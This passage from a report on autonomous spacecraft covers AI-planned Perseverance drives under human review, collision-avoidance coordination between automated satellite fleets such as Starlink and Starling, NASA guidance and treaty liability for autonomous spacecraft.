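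The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced in July that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit, without human intervention. The satellite carried a "watchdog" to detect unfamiliar situations and "guardrails" to step in near safety boundaries. Both ran in "shadow mode", which showed how they would have responded, so they apparently did not constrain the network during the flight. In the announcement, AFRL did not say whether other fault protection was active or whether the ground could have stopped the network.

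### The Perseverance drives and language models in orbit

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes planned by an AI model. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude. Claude used the same images and data as the human planners to produce waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude wrote the commands.

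NASA describes the route as made without input from human route planners, but people checked it before it was sent to the rover. Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance’s First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, a summary by a news aggregator, reports that engineers made minor edits. They also ran the plan on a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. During the drive, the rover's software selected its path between waypoints. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the rover's planners can study those choices afterwards with an animation that shows why the software selected one path over another.

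An advanced planner can therefore work under ground approval. Claude took over a difficult part of the planners' job but had no authority to send the rover anywhere. Two drives are too few to show how often such plans would be unsafe, and both NASA and Anthropic have an interest in presenting their joint project as a success. If later plans also need only minor edits, automation bias could make the engineers' checks less careful.

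Chinese organisations have put language models aboard satellites, but the published accounts do not describe the models commanding the spacecraft. Zhang (2025) reports that a compact model on a satellite from a Wuhan University-led project can analyse images and generate commands, but not that it has authority to command the satellite. The company GuoXing Aerospace announced in January 2026 that it had run a general-purpose model, Qwen3, on its satellites for reasoning tasks, according to China Daily (2026). The World Internet Conference (2026) describes a later experiment in which models in orbit helped to control a humanoid robot on the ground in response to a person's voice commands.

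None of these spacecraft lacked all three constraints:

| Case | Binding limits | Override | Who set the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART, 2005 | A fixed command list, but collision avoidance failed with the navigation | None | NASA and its contractor |
| Qimingxing-1, reported in 2023 | The planner allowed for the satellite's physical limits; no others reported | Probably, through the ground station | The researchers, through the database and planning model |
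| InnoCube, 2025 | A separate program could switch the network off | Yes, during contact | The team, which commanded each orientation |
| AFRL's satellite, 2026 | New guardrails only observed; no others reported | Not reported | AFRL, which set the mission objective |
| Perseverance, 2025 | The approved route and the rover's own safety limits | Engineers could change or reject the plan before uplink | The mission team |

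DART came nearest to operating without a human override. AFRL's satellite may have come nearest to acting without limits, but its announcement gives too little detail to be sure. No spacecraft has come close to setting its own goals.

### Would a spacecraft benefit from fewer constraints?

People can't write specific rules for events they have not foreseen. The survey *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) argues that delays, uncertain surroundings and urgent decisions make both manual control and rigid programming inadequate for many future missions. DART offers some support, since the board found that its fixed commands could not adapt to unexpected inputs. But more flexible software would still have used a position that was wrong by 130 metres. Software can also adapt within limits, as Remote Agent did on Deep Space 1.

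Nobody will have tested how a spacecraft responds to an event that nobody foresaw. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers cannot completely reproduce the conditions of space on Earth. A mistake during a test in orbit could cause a collision whose debris leads to more collisions. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks tend to do well on cases between their training examples and to fail on cases outside them. InnoCube's network did handle wheel faults it had never met in training, but those faults only delayed a turn. The satellite would have been safe if the network had failed, whereas a spacecraft seconds from landing has no comparable safe state.

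The argument from lost contact is stronger. The University of Würzburg suggests that learned control could become vital to a spacecraft's survival where distance or delay makes human intervention impossible. A limit that normally protects a spacecraft might prevent a damaged one from surviving. For example, a rule against firing thrusters without a working star tracker is usually sensible, but it would be fatal for a probe that has permanently lost its tracker and has to turn its solar panels back to the Sun.

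An operator could deal with this by deciding beforehand which limits lapse after a long silence. Limits that protect other people's satellites should stay, because the spacecraft is no less dangerous to them when its radio fails, and because these limits are the only human control left once the operator can no longer override the spacecraft.

Supporters of wider freedom also point to the growing number of spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues consider it infeasible to keep recruiting and training enough operators to staff a control room for each one. This is a good reason to stop approving every action, but Starlink has already done so for avoidance manoeuvres without removing its limits. Large numbers also make a badly chosen goal more dangerous. If InnoCube's designers had missed the flaw in their scoring rule, one small satellite would have wasted some effort. A similar flaw installed across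 a constellation could cause thousands of satellites to make the same mistake.

People write bad rules too, and learned software might avoid some of their errors. Hitomi broke up partly because someone had entered thruster settings with the wrong signs. That is a reason to check human rules more carefully, perhaps with software, but not to remove separate limits, which can still stop a spacecraft when a person or a training process has given it the wrong instructions.

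Overrides can also do harm. SOHO's controllers switched off a gyroscope that was working correctly, and Voyager 2's controllers turned its antenna away from Earth. If software were reliably better than its controllers, removing their override might prevent more accidents than it caused. But the operator would need good evidence of this first. Hobbs and colleagues report that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error, so first impressions are unreliable. InnoCube's team gathered evidence through short tests that they could stop. An operator that removed the override too early could discover its mistake from telemetry, as DART's ground staff did, and be unable to correct it.

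## What does one operator's automation impose on other operators?

Suppose satellites A and B belong to different operators and will soon pass each other, with A 50 metres above B. Tracking is precise enough that both operators would accept a gap of 250 metres. Each satellite's software plans a climb of 300 metres. A's climb alone would put it 350 metres above B, and B's climb alone would put it 250 metres above A. Each plan is safe if the other satellite keeps to its course, but both satellites climb and still pass 50 metres apart.

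A routine burn could do more harm. If B started 50 metres below A and climbed 300 metres to avoid it, while A raised its orbit by 250 metres for an unrelated reason, both would end up at the same height. A's software would have predicted a gap of 300 metres and B's a gap of 250, because neither prediction included the other's burn.

### Why the warning comes too late

The US Space Force compares operators' planned paths with each other as well as with its catalogue. This would reveal both conflicts, but the comparison runs only every eight hours. Suppose it runs at midnight, and both operators then receive CDMs about the 50-metre pass. Their satellites plan their burns at 2 am and fire their engines at 5 am. The next comparison, at 8 am, detects the conflict between the two burns three hours after they happened. NASA warns that the full wait can reach 16 hours, while a Starlink satellite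 in service typically fires its engine within about five hours of settling its plan.

Hejduk and colleagues conclude that when two automated fleets both plan at such short notice, the situation is "simply not resolvable" with the existing process. Making one fleet responsible for all avoidance would not be enough, because the other might be making a routine burn at the same moment. They compare the danger to the 2009 collision between an Iridium communications satellite and the Russian satellite Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, because Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, describe the Russian satellite as defunct, so it can't have been manoeuvring to avoid a collision. The collision does show how a mistake can harm other operators, since it produced about 2,000 pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres,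 much of which could stay in orbit for decades.

Two control-room teams could make the same mistake as A and B, but a team that takes a day or more to plan a burn has time to share the plan and telephone the other operator. According to NASA's handbook, this method doesn't scale easily to large constellations but has proved reliable over years of use. An operator that automates its burns saves its own staff this work but leaves other operators less time to find out what its satellites are about to do.

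### One satellite moves and the other keeps still

An operator can solve the problem by promising not to move its spacecraft. Under NASA's 2021 *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way while NASA's spacecraft hold their course. In the opening example, B could climb safely because A's operator had promised that A would not climb.

SpaceX uses its own propellant and accepts any interruption to its service. It must also supply predicted paths at least three times a day and upload extra conjunction data messages (CDMs) when NASA asks. It must release new satellites at least 5 kilometres above or below the International Space Station's range of orbital heights. Newly launched satellites can't yet rely fully on automatic avoidance, so SpaceX agreed to adjust its launch times to keep them away from NASA's spacecraft.

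NASA gives up some freedom to manoeuvre. It has to contact SpaceX if a mission needs to make an unscreened burn within 24 hours, and it has agreed to try to give eight hours' notice even of an emergency change of course. This matters little for a satellite that rarely manoeuvres, but more for a mission whose operators want to react quickly to an event on the ground.

NASA also depends on software that it doesn't control. The agreement covers cases where a launch problem or a guidance or propulsion failure leaves a Starlink satellite unable to move, and the NASA spacecraft would have to move instead. NASA then needs to hear about the failure in time. SpaceX has agreed to update the satellite's public status "as soon as practical", and both sides promise only "reasonable efforts". The agreement leaves liability to existing law.

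Hejduk and colleagues, who include SpaceX staff, consider the arrangement effective but doubt that it would scale to several large automated constellations. It requires one operator to refrain from manoeuvring. NASA can usually do this with its spacecraft, but an operator that adjusts its satellites' positions every day can't easily promise this to another constellation's operator.

### One satellite acts early and the other late

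Other companies' satellites sometimes pass through Starlink's orbits on the way to their own. SpaceX usually handles these encounters with what it calls "time-domain deconfliction". The operator of the transiting satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision while the closest approach is still a long time away, and SpaceX takes over as that time gets nearer. If the first operator's burn fails or only partly reduces the risk, the Starlink satellite can still move. The two companies don't need to speak each time one of them acts.

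SpaceX does not say when the responsibility shifts. If it shifted 24 hours before closest approach, the transiting satellite's operator would have to choose a safe path by then, publish it and keep to it. Only the Starlink satellite could change course in the last 24 hours, so the two would never manoeuvre at the same time. The arrangement would still depend on fast communication. If the transiting operator published a change just before the deadline, the Space Force's screening might not pass it on for 16 hours, and the Starlink satellite could plan its burn from the old path.

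The operator that acts early will make more unnecessary burns than SpaceX, whose burns will be fewer but larger. This division seems reasonable when the transiting satellite is already firing its engine to climb, since its operator may only need to change the timing of a burn. But operators don't always follow the principle that a transiting satellite should give way. Newman and Hejduk report that large constellations have worked out their own variations.

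### Claiming responsibility by machine

NASA and SpaceX tested a more flexible system in Starling 1.5, the trial with NASA's four Starling satellites, which fly close to some of Starlink's orbits. Their computers determined which side would move for each conjunction, rather than the two organisations fixing this in advance.

A computer on the ground holds the latest planned path of every participating satellite. When an operator submits a new path, the computer compares it with the others. The designers wanted it to send any CDMs within a minute. In the opening example, the second operator to submit its plan would learn about the 50-metre gap before its satellite moved. An operator can submit a path to test it, propose one that it will fly if the check finds no serious conjunction, or declare that it will fly a path whatever the result.

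The designers first considered accepting only paths that caused no serious conjunctions. Hejduk and colleagues explain why they abandoned this idea:

- A satellite that can't manoeuvre will sometimes drift into another's path, and rejecting its predicted path would not move it.
- Activity on the Sun can change the drag on satellites in low orbit. A routine update might then reveal a conflict although neither operator had planned a burn.
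- The operator that submitted the later path would have to move. Operators could avoid some of this work by updating their paths less often, which would make everyone's data worse.

The designers also considered a central computer that would decide which spacecraft should move. It would have needed private information about every fleet and a way to handle each special agreement between operators. Governments would have had to accept its decisions, which the designers thought unlikely.

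They settled on a shared list of serious conjunctions. Each entry starts as "none", meaning that neither operator has taken a position. An operator can then mark it "claimed" and submit a new path that resolves the problem, or mark it "refused". An operator may have an innocent reason to refuse, such as a satellite that cannot move, a warning that came too late, or a probability below its threshold.

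The list has an advantage over a fixed rule because A's operator can see when nobody has accepted responsibility for the conjunction and move A in time. Under a rule that requires B to move, A's operator can't tell whether B's operator has received the warning or lost contact with its satellite.

However, an operator can exploit this by waiting. Suppose A's operator has to commit to a manoeuvre 24 hours before closest approach, while B's operator can decide 12 hours before. If B's operator says nothing, A's operator must either claim the conjunction or trust B's operator to act later. The operator with faster software could leave the manoeuvre to the other every time. Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that licensing authorities issue guidance and check the record of claims. This might discourage a company that repeatedly did this, if its own authority was willing to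 act.

A fault in one Starling satellite delayed the start from January to May 2024. NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility through the service, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre without human control to resolve a close approach with a Starlink satellite. In its account of the mission, revised in March 2026, NASA calls the event a "conjunction simulation test". That suggests the satellites were not in serious danger, which would fit the plan to practise on low-risk conjunctions.

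This result is encouraging for the sequence from screening to claim to burn. But NASA's two accounts describe only one manoeuvre and give no figures for missed warnings or disputed claims. Starling had volunteered to move, so the manoeuvre did not test what happens when both operators wait, or when both want to make routine burns at once.

SpaceX built the screening service and planned to keep running it for other operators. The owner of the largest fleet therefore also hosts the system its competitors use to negotiate with it. The system does not assign responsibility, so SpaceX has less opportunity to favour itself, but competitors would still have to send SpaceX their plans. Newman and Hejduk suggested that such a computer could be placed in a neutral country, which would ease suspicion between governments as well as companies.

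### What NASA recommends for automated fleets

NASA's August 2026 handbook recommends nine practices for constellations with automated manoeuvring. One is to request CDMs for a large volume around each satellite, as Starlink does. The table lists the others.

| Practice | How it helps other operators |
|---|---|
| Send details of a planned burn to the ground early enough for screening and a response | They have time to find a conflict |
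| Publish the planned path, with realistic uncertainties, for anyone to download | They can plan around it |
| Carry out the published burn unless safety requires a change | They can rely on the prediction |
| Keep the ability to pause or abort any planned burn | The satellite's operator can stop a burn if they report a problem |
| Be able to suspend automatic avoidance temporarily | They can move without the satellite also moving |
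| Submit a new path quickly if a burn does not go as planned | They know the old prediction is wrong |
| Keep the satellite's public status up to date | They know whether it can manoeuvre |
| Confirm that the satellite has the conjunction data on board and will act on them | They know that it is responding |

These practices reduce the benefits of automation. NASA wants a satellite to keep to its published plan even if its software later finds a more efficient one. NASA also wants up to 16 hours' notice with the present screening, so a satellite that can plan a burn in minutes may have to wait most of a day to carry it out. An operator may not have 16 hours before an urgent avoidance burn, and faster screening would then help more than stricter compliance.

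While automatic avoidance is suspended, the satellite may not respond to debris or a third satellite, so people have to watch for both. If the other operator fails to move its satellite, neither satellite will avoid the collision. The two operators therefore need to agree when automatic avoidance will be switched back on, and the command can be sent only during a contact window.

The handbook offers all this as advice to companies. It still describes automatic exchange of manoeuvre plans between operators as something for the future, although Starling 1.5 has tested it.

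### Four disputes

The dispute over ESA's Aeolus satellite in 2019 began with a disagreement about risk. According to Borowitz and colleagues, ESA contacted SpaceX about a week before the predicted encounter to ask whether it would move its Starlink satellite. SpaceX declined because the probability of collision was only about 1 in 50,000. The probability then rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA tried several more times to reach SpaceX, got no reply, moved Aeolus and announced the manoeuvre publicly. SpaceX later blamed a fault in its email system.

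Human contact failed in this case. Both operators had the information they needed, and their first exchange worked, but the software that carried their messages then failed. Neither operator blamed the software that flew the satellites. SpaceX's current threshold for moving a satellite, a collision probability of 3 in 10 million, might have prevented the dispute. In its first reply, SpaceX dismissed a probability of 1 in 50,000, which is about 67 times the current threshold, so a Starlink satellite would now be expected to move.

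In 2021 OneWeb, whose satellites climb through Starlink's orbits, publicly described a near miss in which SpaceX had switched off a satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could steer clear. SpaceX told the US communications regulator that there had been no near miss and that the collision probability had never reached the level at which a manoeuvre was needed. The companies had managed to contact each other, and neither account points to faulty flight software. The companies mainly disagreed about how dangerous the encounter was. If SpaceX did switch off the software, it took the precaution NASA now recommends, but people then had to negotiate a manoeuvre that automation should have made routine. By 2023 the two companies had agreed how OneWeb's satellites would pass through Starlink's orbits.

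In December 2021, China told the United Nations that Starlink satellites had twice come dangerously close to its crewed space station, which had moved to avoid them. The United States replied that its tracking had not shown a significant probability of collision, and that it knew of no attempt by China to contact SpaceX or US officials beforehand.

Both accounts could be true. The risk may have been low by the US calculation, but the people responsible for a crew could reasonably want a wider margin, especially if they did not know when the Starlink satellite would next fire its engine. According to the US account, the two sides did not make contact because nobody called. They also lacked shared data on each spacecraft's planned movements. As Borowitz and colleagues describe them, neither the complaint nor the reply shows that Starlink's avoidance software malfunctioned.

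The most recent dispute followed the launch of a Chinese Kinetica-1 rocket in December 2025. SpaceX said that one of the rocket's satellites had passed close to a Starlink satellite and that, as far as it knew, nobody had coordinated with SpaceX. CAS Space, which launched the rocket, answered that it had chosen the launch time to avoid known objects and that the encounter happened after the launch mission had ended.

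If both companies are right, the failure was in data and in the handover between organisations. A launch company checks for collisions during the launch, and the satellite's operator becomes responsible afterwards. There is a gap between the two before the Space Force starts screening the new satellites. In its July 2026 report, SpaceX says operators can reduce the risk by arranging temporary catalogue numbers before launch and publishing each satellite's path soon after release, but complains that many do neither. Better avoidance software on the Starlink satellite would not have helped if it had no data on the new satellite.

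SpaceX has similar complaints about satellites already in service. Some operators stop publishing paths for long periods or announce burns too late for screening. Others publish paths that are physically impossible for their satellites, or claim far more accuracy than they have. SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their plans nor their contact details. Even a well-chosen avoidance rule can fail when other operators are this careless.

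### Who carries the cost

SpaceX says it usually moves its own satellites to avoid those of other operators. It reports that other operators moved their satellites for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the half-year to May 2026, not counting moves made under agreements such as time-domain deconfliction. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the same period.

The comparison overstates the difference. SpaceX does not say how many of its manoeuvres were to avoid debris, which can't manoeuvre. It admits that it can't easily count manoeuvres under its agreements with transiting operators, and these are the cases in which others are most likely to move. An operator could also move without telling SpaceX. Starlink's threshold is also so low that its satellites often act long before the collision probability reaches the level at which another operator would respond, which saves that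 operator a burn.

Manoeuvre counts also leave out the work operators do when their spacecraft stay put. NASA has to plan further ahead, and every operator near a large constellation has to process the warnings it receives. Borowitz and colleagues report that in March 2023 OneWeb was receiving about 53,000 conjunction data messages and making six to eight manoeuvres a day, or roughly 7,600 messages per manoeuvre. Not all of these warnings concerned Starlink, but they show how much checking an operator may have to do even when it rarely manoeuvres.

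SpaceX's satellites seem to use most of the propellant burned to avoid collisions in these encounters. Whether SpaceX bears more than its share of the burden is unclear, because orbital calculations can't determine which operator caused a conjunction. Many of the encounters would not happen if SpaceX had not chosen to operate thousands of satellites in these orbits, but other operators also chose to fly there, some of them after Starlink.

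Figures for the objects that Starlink avoids most often have the same limitation, because a satellite can rank high by flying in a crowded orbit even if its operator behaves well. In *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink*, Bela reports that seven Chinese objects among the top 20 accounted for 3,732 manoeuvres between June and November 2025, or 2.5 per cent of the total. In the next half-year, five Chinese satellites in the top ten accounted for 7,037 manoeuvres, and four belonging to the Earth-imaging company Satellogic for 5,192.

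A general right-of-way rule would divide the work of avoiding collisions differently. Borowitz and colleagues simulated a year of traffic among 5,824 working satellites, starting in January 2023, and tested rules based on a satellite's mass, type of owner and country. Making the lighter satellite move used less propellant than making the heavier one move, and shared the work more evenly. The propellant saving makes sense because a heavier satellite needs more propellant for the same change in speed.

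The lighter satellite can't always move, however, because many university satellites have no engine. An operator might also prefer to move its own large, expensive satellite instead of trusting a student team to act. The simulation shows that a rule which looks neutral can favour some operators over others, but it left out debris, so it can't show how a rule would affect an operator's total workload. A clear rule would simplify automation, since software on both satellites could work out which should move even if their operators had never spoken.

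### TraCSS is still a pilot

The US government's civil screening service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), could remove much of the delay behind the problem in the opening example. Via Satellite's *Office of Space Commerce Releases Update to TraCSS Beta With On-Demand Screening* (2025) reported that operators testing it could submit planned paths at any time and get results within two to five minutes. If A's and B's operators both used it and waited for the results before moving, the second to submit would discover the conflict, though the two operators would still have to decide which satellite should move.

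The Office of Space Commerce's *“Pilot User” Map* lists 52 TraCSS pilot users and two government accounts, for the United Kingdom and Australia, which together had more than 11,125 satellites as of June 2026. Judging by SpaceX's manoeuvre rates, Starlink averaged about 9,800 satellites over the six months to May. If the total includes all of those, the other participants had only about 1,300. TraCSS may therefore cover most working satellites but miss many of the operators that Starlink has to deal with.

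*TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) reported in late August that more than 70 satellite owners and operators had joined TraCSS. Its future has been uncertain for over a year. Payload's *NOAA Proposes Terminating TraCSS Program* describes a budget proposal for 2026 that would have ended the system's federal funding and cut the Office of Space Commerce's budget to $10 million, from $65 million in 2024. Bills in both houses of Congress restored at least part of the system's money, according to ISS Tracker's *Office of Space Commerce weighing options for TraCSS user fees*. The office had planned to introduce a full production version in early 2026 but missed that date.

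The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told a House subcommittee that work was continuing with 2026 funds while officials considered how to organise and pay for the system in future, FedScoop reports. One option is to charge users, which might give TraCSS a steadier income. But a fee could also discourage small operators from joining, and each satellite whose plans are missing makes the system's results less useful to other operators.

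## Who is liable when an autonomous spacecraft does harm?

If two satellites collide, only the government of the wrecked satellite's owner can claim under the space treaties, and it has to claim from another government, not from the company whose satellite caused the damage. The main treaties, from 1967 and 1972, contain no rules about software. They make states responsible for what their companies do in space, whether a person or a computer fired the engine.

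### What states owe each other

Three articles of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty (reprinted in United Nations, 2002) are relevant to automation.

Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty doesn't specify what supervision involves. The space lawyer Jesús Bernal Allende argues that the duty to supervise made sense when people checked in regularly, but that it fails when thousands of satellites make decisions faster than anyone can review them. He was speaking on *How Is Space Law Adapting to Autonomous Missions?*, a podcast from Kratos, which sells satellite ground systems.

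Article VI requires less than Bernal assumes. The state has to supervise the activity, but it can do so without watching each burn, by requiring reports, examining software changes and withdrawing a licence. Bernal's objection is stronger against unconstrained autonomy, because a state can hardly supervise a spacecraft that its own operator cannot stop.

Some people in the industry would accept very light supervision. *Clearing the Path to Mission Authorization* (2025), a position paper from AIAA, an American professional society for aerospace engineers, says it is difficult or impossible for the US government to monitor many commercial activities effectively. It proposes that companies inform the government of any substantive change from the operations described in their application. The company would decide whether a new version of the avoidance software counted as substantive.

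Under Article VIII, the state that has a spacecraft on its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it, meaning the legal right to decide what it does. This right doesn't depend on a working radio link, so a state would keep it even over a spacecraft like DART, which had no means of receiving commands.

Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" to each other's interests. A state must consult others before an activity if it has reason to believe that the activity would cause them potentially harmful interference. Another state that expects interference may request consultation, but the article gives it no veto. A government that licensed an avoidance system knowing that it clashed with a foreign fleet's system would arguably have a duty to consult, though at first the government itself would decide whether it had reason to believe the system would cause harmful interference.

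### Damage on the ground

The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, has separate rules for damage on Earth and damage in space. Both apply to the "launching State", which means any state that launches an object or procures its launch, or from whose territory or facility it is launched. One satellite can therefore have several launching states, and the state that now supervises its operator may not be one of them.

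The launching state is absolutely liable when its space object harms people or property on the ground, or an aircraft in flight. The claimant has to prove that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The launching state can reduce what it owes only by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose. This defence fails if the launching state's own activities broke international law.

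In 1978 the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada made a claim, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, according to Orbital Radar's online glossary entry *Liability Convention (1972)*. Under the absolute liability rule, Canada didn't need to prove why the satellite had fallen. If an autonomous spacecraft caused the same kind of damage, the rule would apply whether an engineer had approved its last manoeuvre or its software had chosen it.

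Absolute liability does not guarantee compensation. The injured person's state presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the state responsible. If a year of negotiation fails, either state can have a three-member commission set up. The commission's decision binds them only if both have agreed that it will. Otherwise, they need only consider it in good faith.

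### Damage in orbit

When one state's space object damages another's in space, the victim has to show that the fault lies with the launching state or with "persons for whom it is responsible". The Convention defines damage, launching, launching state and space object, but not fault.

The difference between the two rules is reasonable. People on the ground gain little from most of the satellites that pass overhead and can't get out of the way if one falls. Satellite operators have chosen to be in orbit, and when two of their satellites collide at ten kilometres a second, neither can be singled out as the one that hit the other.

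Only Iridium 33 could still manoeuvre when it collided with the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 on 10 February 2009. A claimant against Russia would have had to prove that leaving a dead satellite in a busy orbit was a fault, although the Liability Convention does not require anyone to remove one. Russia could have replied that Iridium's operator should have moved its satellite out of the way.

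Nobody has tested these arguments. Orbital Radar's entry, as reviewed in September 2026, reports that Cosmos 954 is still the only case in which a state has formally invoked the Convention. So no formal claim has established what counts as fault in orbit, with or without automation.

Each fragment from the collision counts as part of the original space object, so its launching state could be liable if the fragment destroyed a third country's satellite years later. The victim would first have to find out which satellite the fragment came from. If it could then show that either of the two launching states had been at fault, it could claim full compensation from either of them. The two states would divide the compensation according to their shares of the fault, or equally if nobody could establish the shares.

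### One collision under the three arrangements

Suppose a Canadian company operates a satellite under a Canadian licence. It bought its flight software from a German supplier and launched from India. Forty hours before a close approach to a Brazilian satellite, a conjunction data message (CDM) gives a collision probability of 1 in 1,000, ten times the company's manoeuvre threshold. The Brazilian satellite has no engine. The Canadian satellite stays on its path, and the two satellites collide.

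Under ground approval, engineers prepare a burn, but the duty manager decides to wait for better tracking data, and the next conjunction data message (CDM) arrives after the last usable contact window. Under pre-authorised autonomy, an error in a recent software update makes the satellite discard the warning as out of date. Under unconstrained autonomy, the software interprets the warning correctly but does not move the satellite, because the weights it uses, which nobody set, favour saving propellant.

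| Where fault could lie | Ground approval | Pre-authorised autonomy | Unconstrained autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver | Waited when a careful manager would have acted | Nobody approved this decision | Nobody approved this decision |
| The rule-setter | Set no deadline for deciding before the last contact | Set no rule for what to do when valid data are missing | Set no binding rules |
| The software supplier | Probably none, unless its software understated the risk | Wrote the faulty update | Sold a system that could prefer saving propellant to avoiding a collision |
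| The operator | Had too few contact windows or staff | Released the update without an adequate test | Launched a satellite it could not stop |
| The licensing state | Licensed an operator that could not respond in time | Did not ask for evidence that the system worked | Authorised an activity it could not go on supervising |

In the manager's defence, waiting may have been sensible until the last contact window approached, because the chance of a collision was only 1 in 1,000 and most high-risk conjunctions become less serious as tracking improves. Brazil would have to show that the decision was careless given what the manager knew, since the collision alone doesn't prove carelessness.

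In the case of the faulty update, several people at two companies made the important decisions weeks before the collision. Possibly none of them did anything very wrong. The operator is still the most likely to be at fault, because it chose to install the update on a working satellite and could have tested it with an old CDM.

Fault may be easiest to show under unconstrained autonomy, even though there is no approver or rule to examine. The operator launched a satellite that could endanger others and kept no way to stop it. If that was careless, Brazil can show fault without knowing why the software gave so much weight to saving propellant.

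Brazil then has to find a state that must pay. India is a launching state because the rocket left from its territory, but it would probably argue that it isn't responsible for a Canadian company's staff. Canada is responsible for the company under Article VI. But the Convention makes Canada a launching state only if it procured the launch, and it doesn't specify whether a private company's purchase of a launch counts as procurement by its government. If it doesn't count, Canada could escape liability despite having the closest connection to the fault, and Brazil would have to claim against India, which could deny any fault.

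Germany isn't a launching state, so Brazil can't claim from it under the Liability Convention for the supplier's error. The Convention allows the Brazilian owner to sue the Canadian operator in Canada's courts instead, but Brazil can't pursue a treaty claim for the same damage while that suit is under way. The operator could try to recover its own losses from the supplier if their contract permits it.

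The Convention excludes damage to nationals of the launching state, so it would not have applied if both satellites had belonged to American companies and the United States had launched the one at fault. American courts would have to settle any dispute between Starlink and another US operator under American law.

### Does fault need a human error?

The Convention can be read as requiring that a person has done something wrong. The word "fault" normally implies blame, and the text refers to the fault of "persons", which excludes software. Governments that ratified the Convention could reasonably object if a commission later held them liable for an accident that nobody caused through carelessness. But under this reading, an operator could reduce its state's liability by taking people out of its decisions.

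The other reading compares the whole operation with what a careful operator would have done, so the claimant doesn't have to name an individual. The text also supports this reading, because it mentions the state's own fault separately from that of persons, and a state can only be at fault through the way it organises things. A commission could then use the duties of supervision and due regard as standards of care. However, a breach of Article VI alone might not be enough. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry on space law, notes that the Outer Space Treaty does not explicitly connect the responsibility in Article VI with the liability in Article VII.

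Bernal takes the second approach. He tells Kratos that, for absolute liability, it makes no legal difference whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. When fault matters and there is no human command to examine, he would look at the design, the decision to deploy the system and the level of supervision. His test, which he calls "functional intentionality", is whether the operator could have anticipated the outcome from what the system was optimised to do. If the outcome was consistent with that purpose, he considers the operator to have had the means to foresee it.

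Looking for an earlier human decision is sensible, and it fits the faulty update well. But the test may assign fault too broadly. Almost anything an optimiser does is consistent with what somebody built it to do, so an operator could be at fault for an outcome that no reasonable engineer would have predicted, which would in effect be strict liability. Bernal is also confident that the test would hold up in court, although states have never litigated a collision under the Convention.

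In a written interview, also with Kratos, he proposes a different standard for judging the software's own decisions. An investigator would ask whether a decision was within the best range that the system's design permitted, given its data, limits and objectives. This would protect an operator from being judged in hindsight, but it would also clear a system that followed a bad design perfectly. DART's avoidance software might pass, because it acted on a calculated position that put its target 130 metres away. The fault would then lie with the people who let the avoidance software depend on the faulty navigation, which is roughly what the investigation board concluded.

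Liability is hardest to assign when two systems both work as designed, like satellites A and B in the earlier example, whose avoidance burns cancelled out. Bernal's rule assigns primary liability to the system whose interpretation caused the greater departure from the best outcome. A and B made the same mistake for the same reason, so the rule can't determine which is primarily liable. He accepts that in such a case no one may have been negligent.

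A collision caused by short-notice burns that an operator hadn't shared was perhaps unforeseeable before engineers from NASA and SpaceX described the problem in print in 2023. An operator that now lets its fleet plan such burns without sharing them would find it difficult to claim that it couldn't have foreseen a collision. What counts as fault under the treaty can change as the industry learns, even if the text stays the same.

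An operator could also be at fault because of a commitment made by its computer, such as a "claimed" conjunction in the Starling 1.5 trial. Bernal argues that an autonomous system should bind its operator within the authority the operator has expressly delegated. On that principle, if the computer claimed a conjunction and the satellite then failed to move, the operator would have broken a commitment that the other side had relied on. A broken commitment would be much easier to prove than a badly chosen threshold.

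### What licences require in late 2026

A written duty would give a commission a firmer standard for judging conduct. The most recent set of written duties comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radios on American commercial satellites and, through those licences, has come to regulate debris and collision risk. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) adopted its proposed Part 100 rules on 22 July.

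The FCC now directly requires an operator that receives a conjunction warning to take "all possible steps to assess and mitigate the collision risk". Previously, applicants had to certify that they would do so. Operators must also file their ephemerides with a provider of tracking services. The FCC encourages them to do this every eight hours for satellites in or passing through orbits below 2,000 kilometres, and every 24 hours for higher ones. They must name a contact for collision avoidance and update the details within ten days of a change. The FCC had considered 48 hours but accepted companies' objection that this could fall over a weekend.

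These duties don't favour human or automated control. The FCC's explanation of them doesn't require a person to approve a burn or the ground to be able to stop one. NASA's handbook recommends, but doesn't require, an ability to abort. Several companies asked for a contact available at all hours and able to make operational decisions, which would come close to a human override. The FCC's discussion supports the idea, but the requirement it describes is only for a point of contact. That person may have no authority over the satellite, or no communication window in which to command it.

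Under a literal reading of "all possible steps", the manager in the Canadian example, who could have sent the burn but chose to wait, would fall short. Any operator that ignored a conjunction below its threshold might also fall short, although the FCC can hardly mean that every warning requires a manoeuvre. A breach of an American licence would not automatically be fault under international law, but it would be useful evidence of fault, since the operator had accepted the duty.

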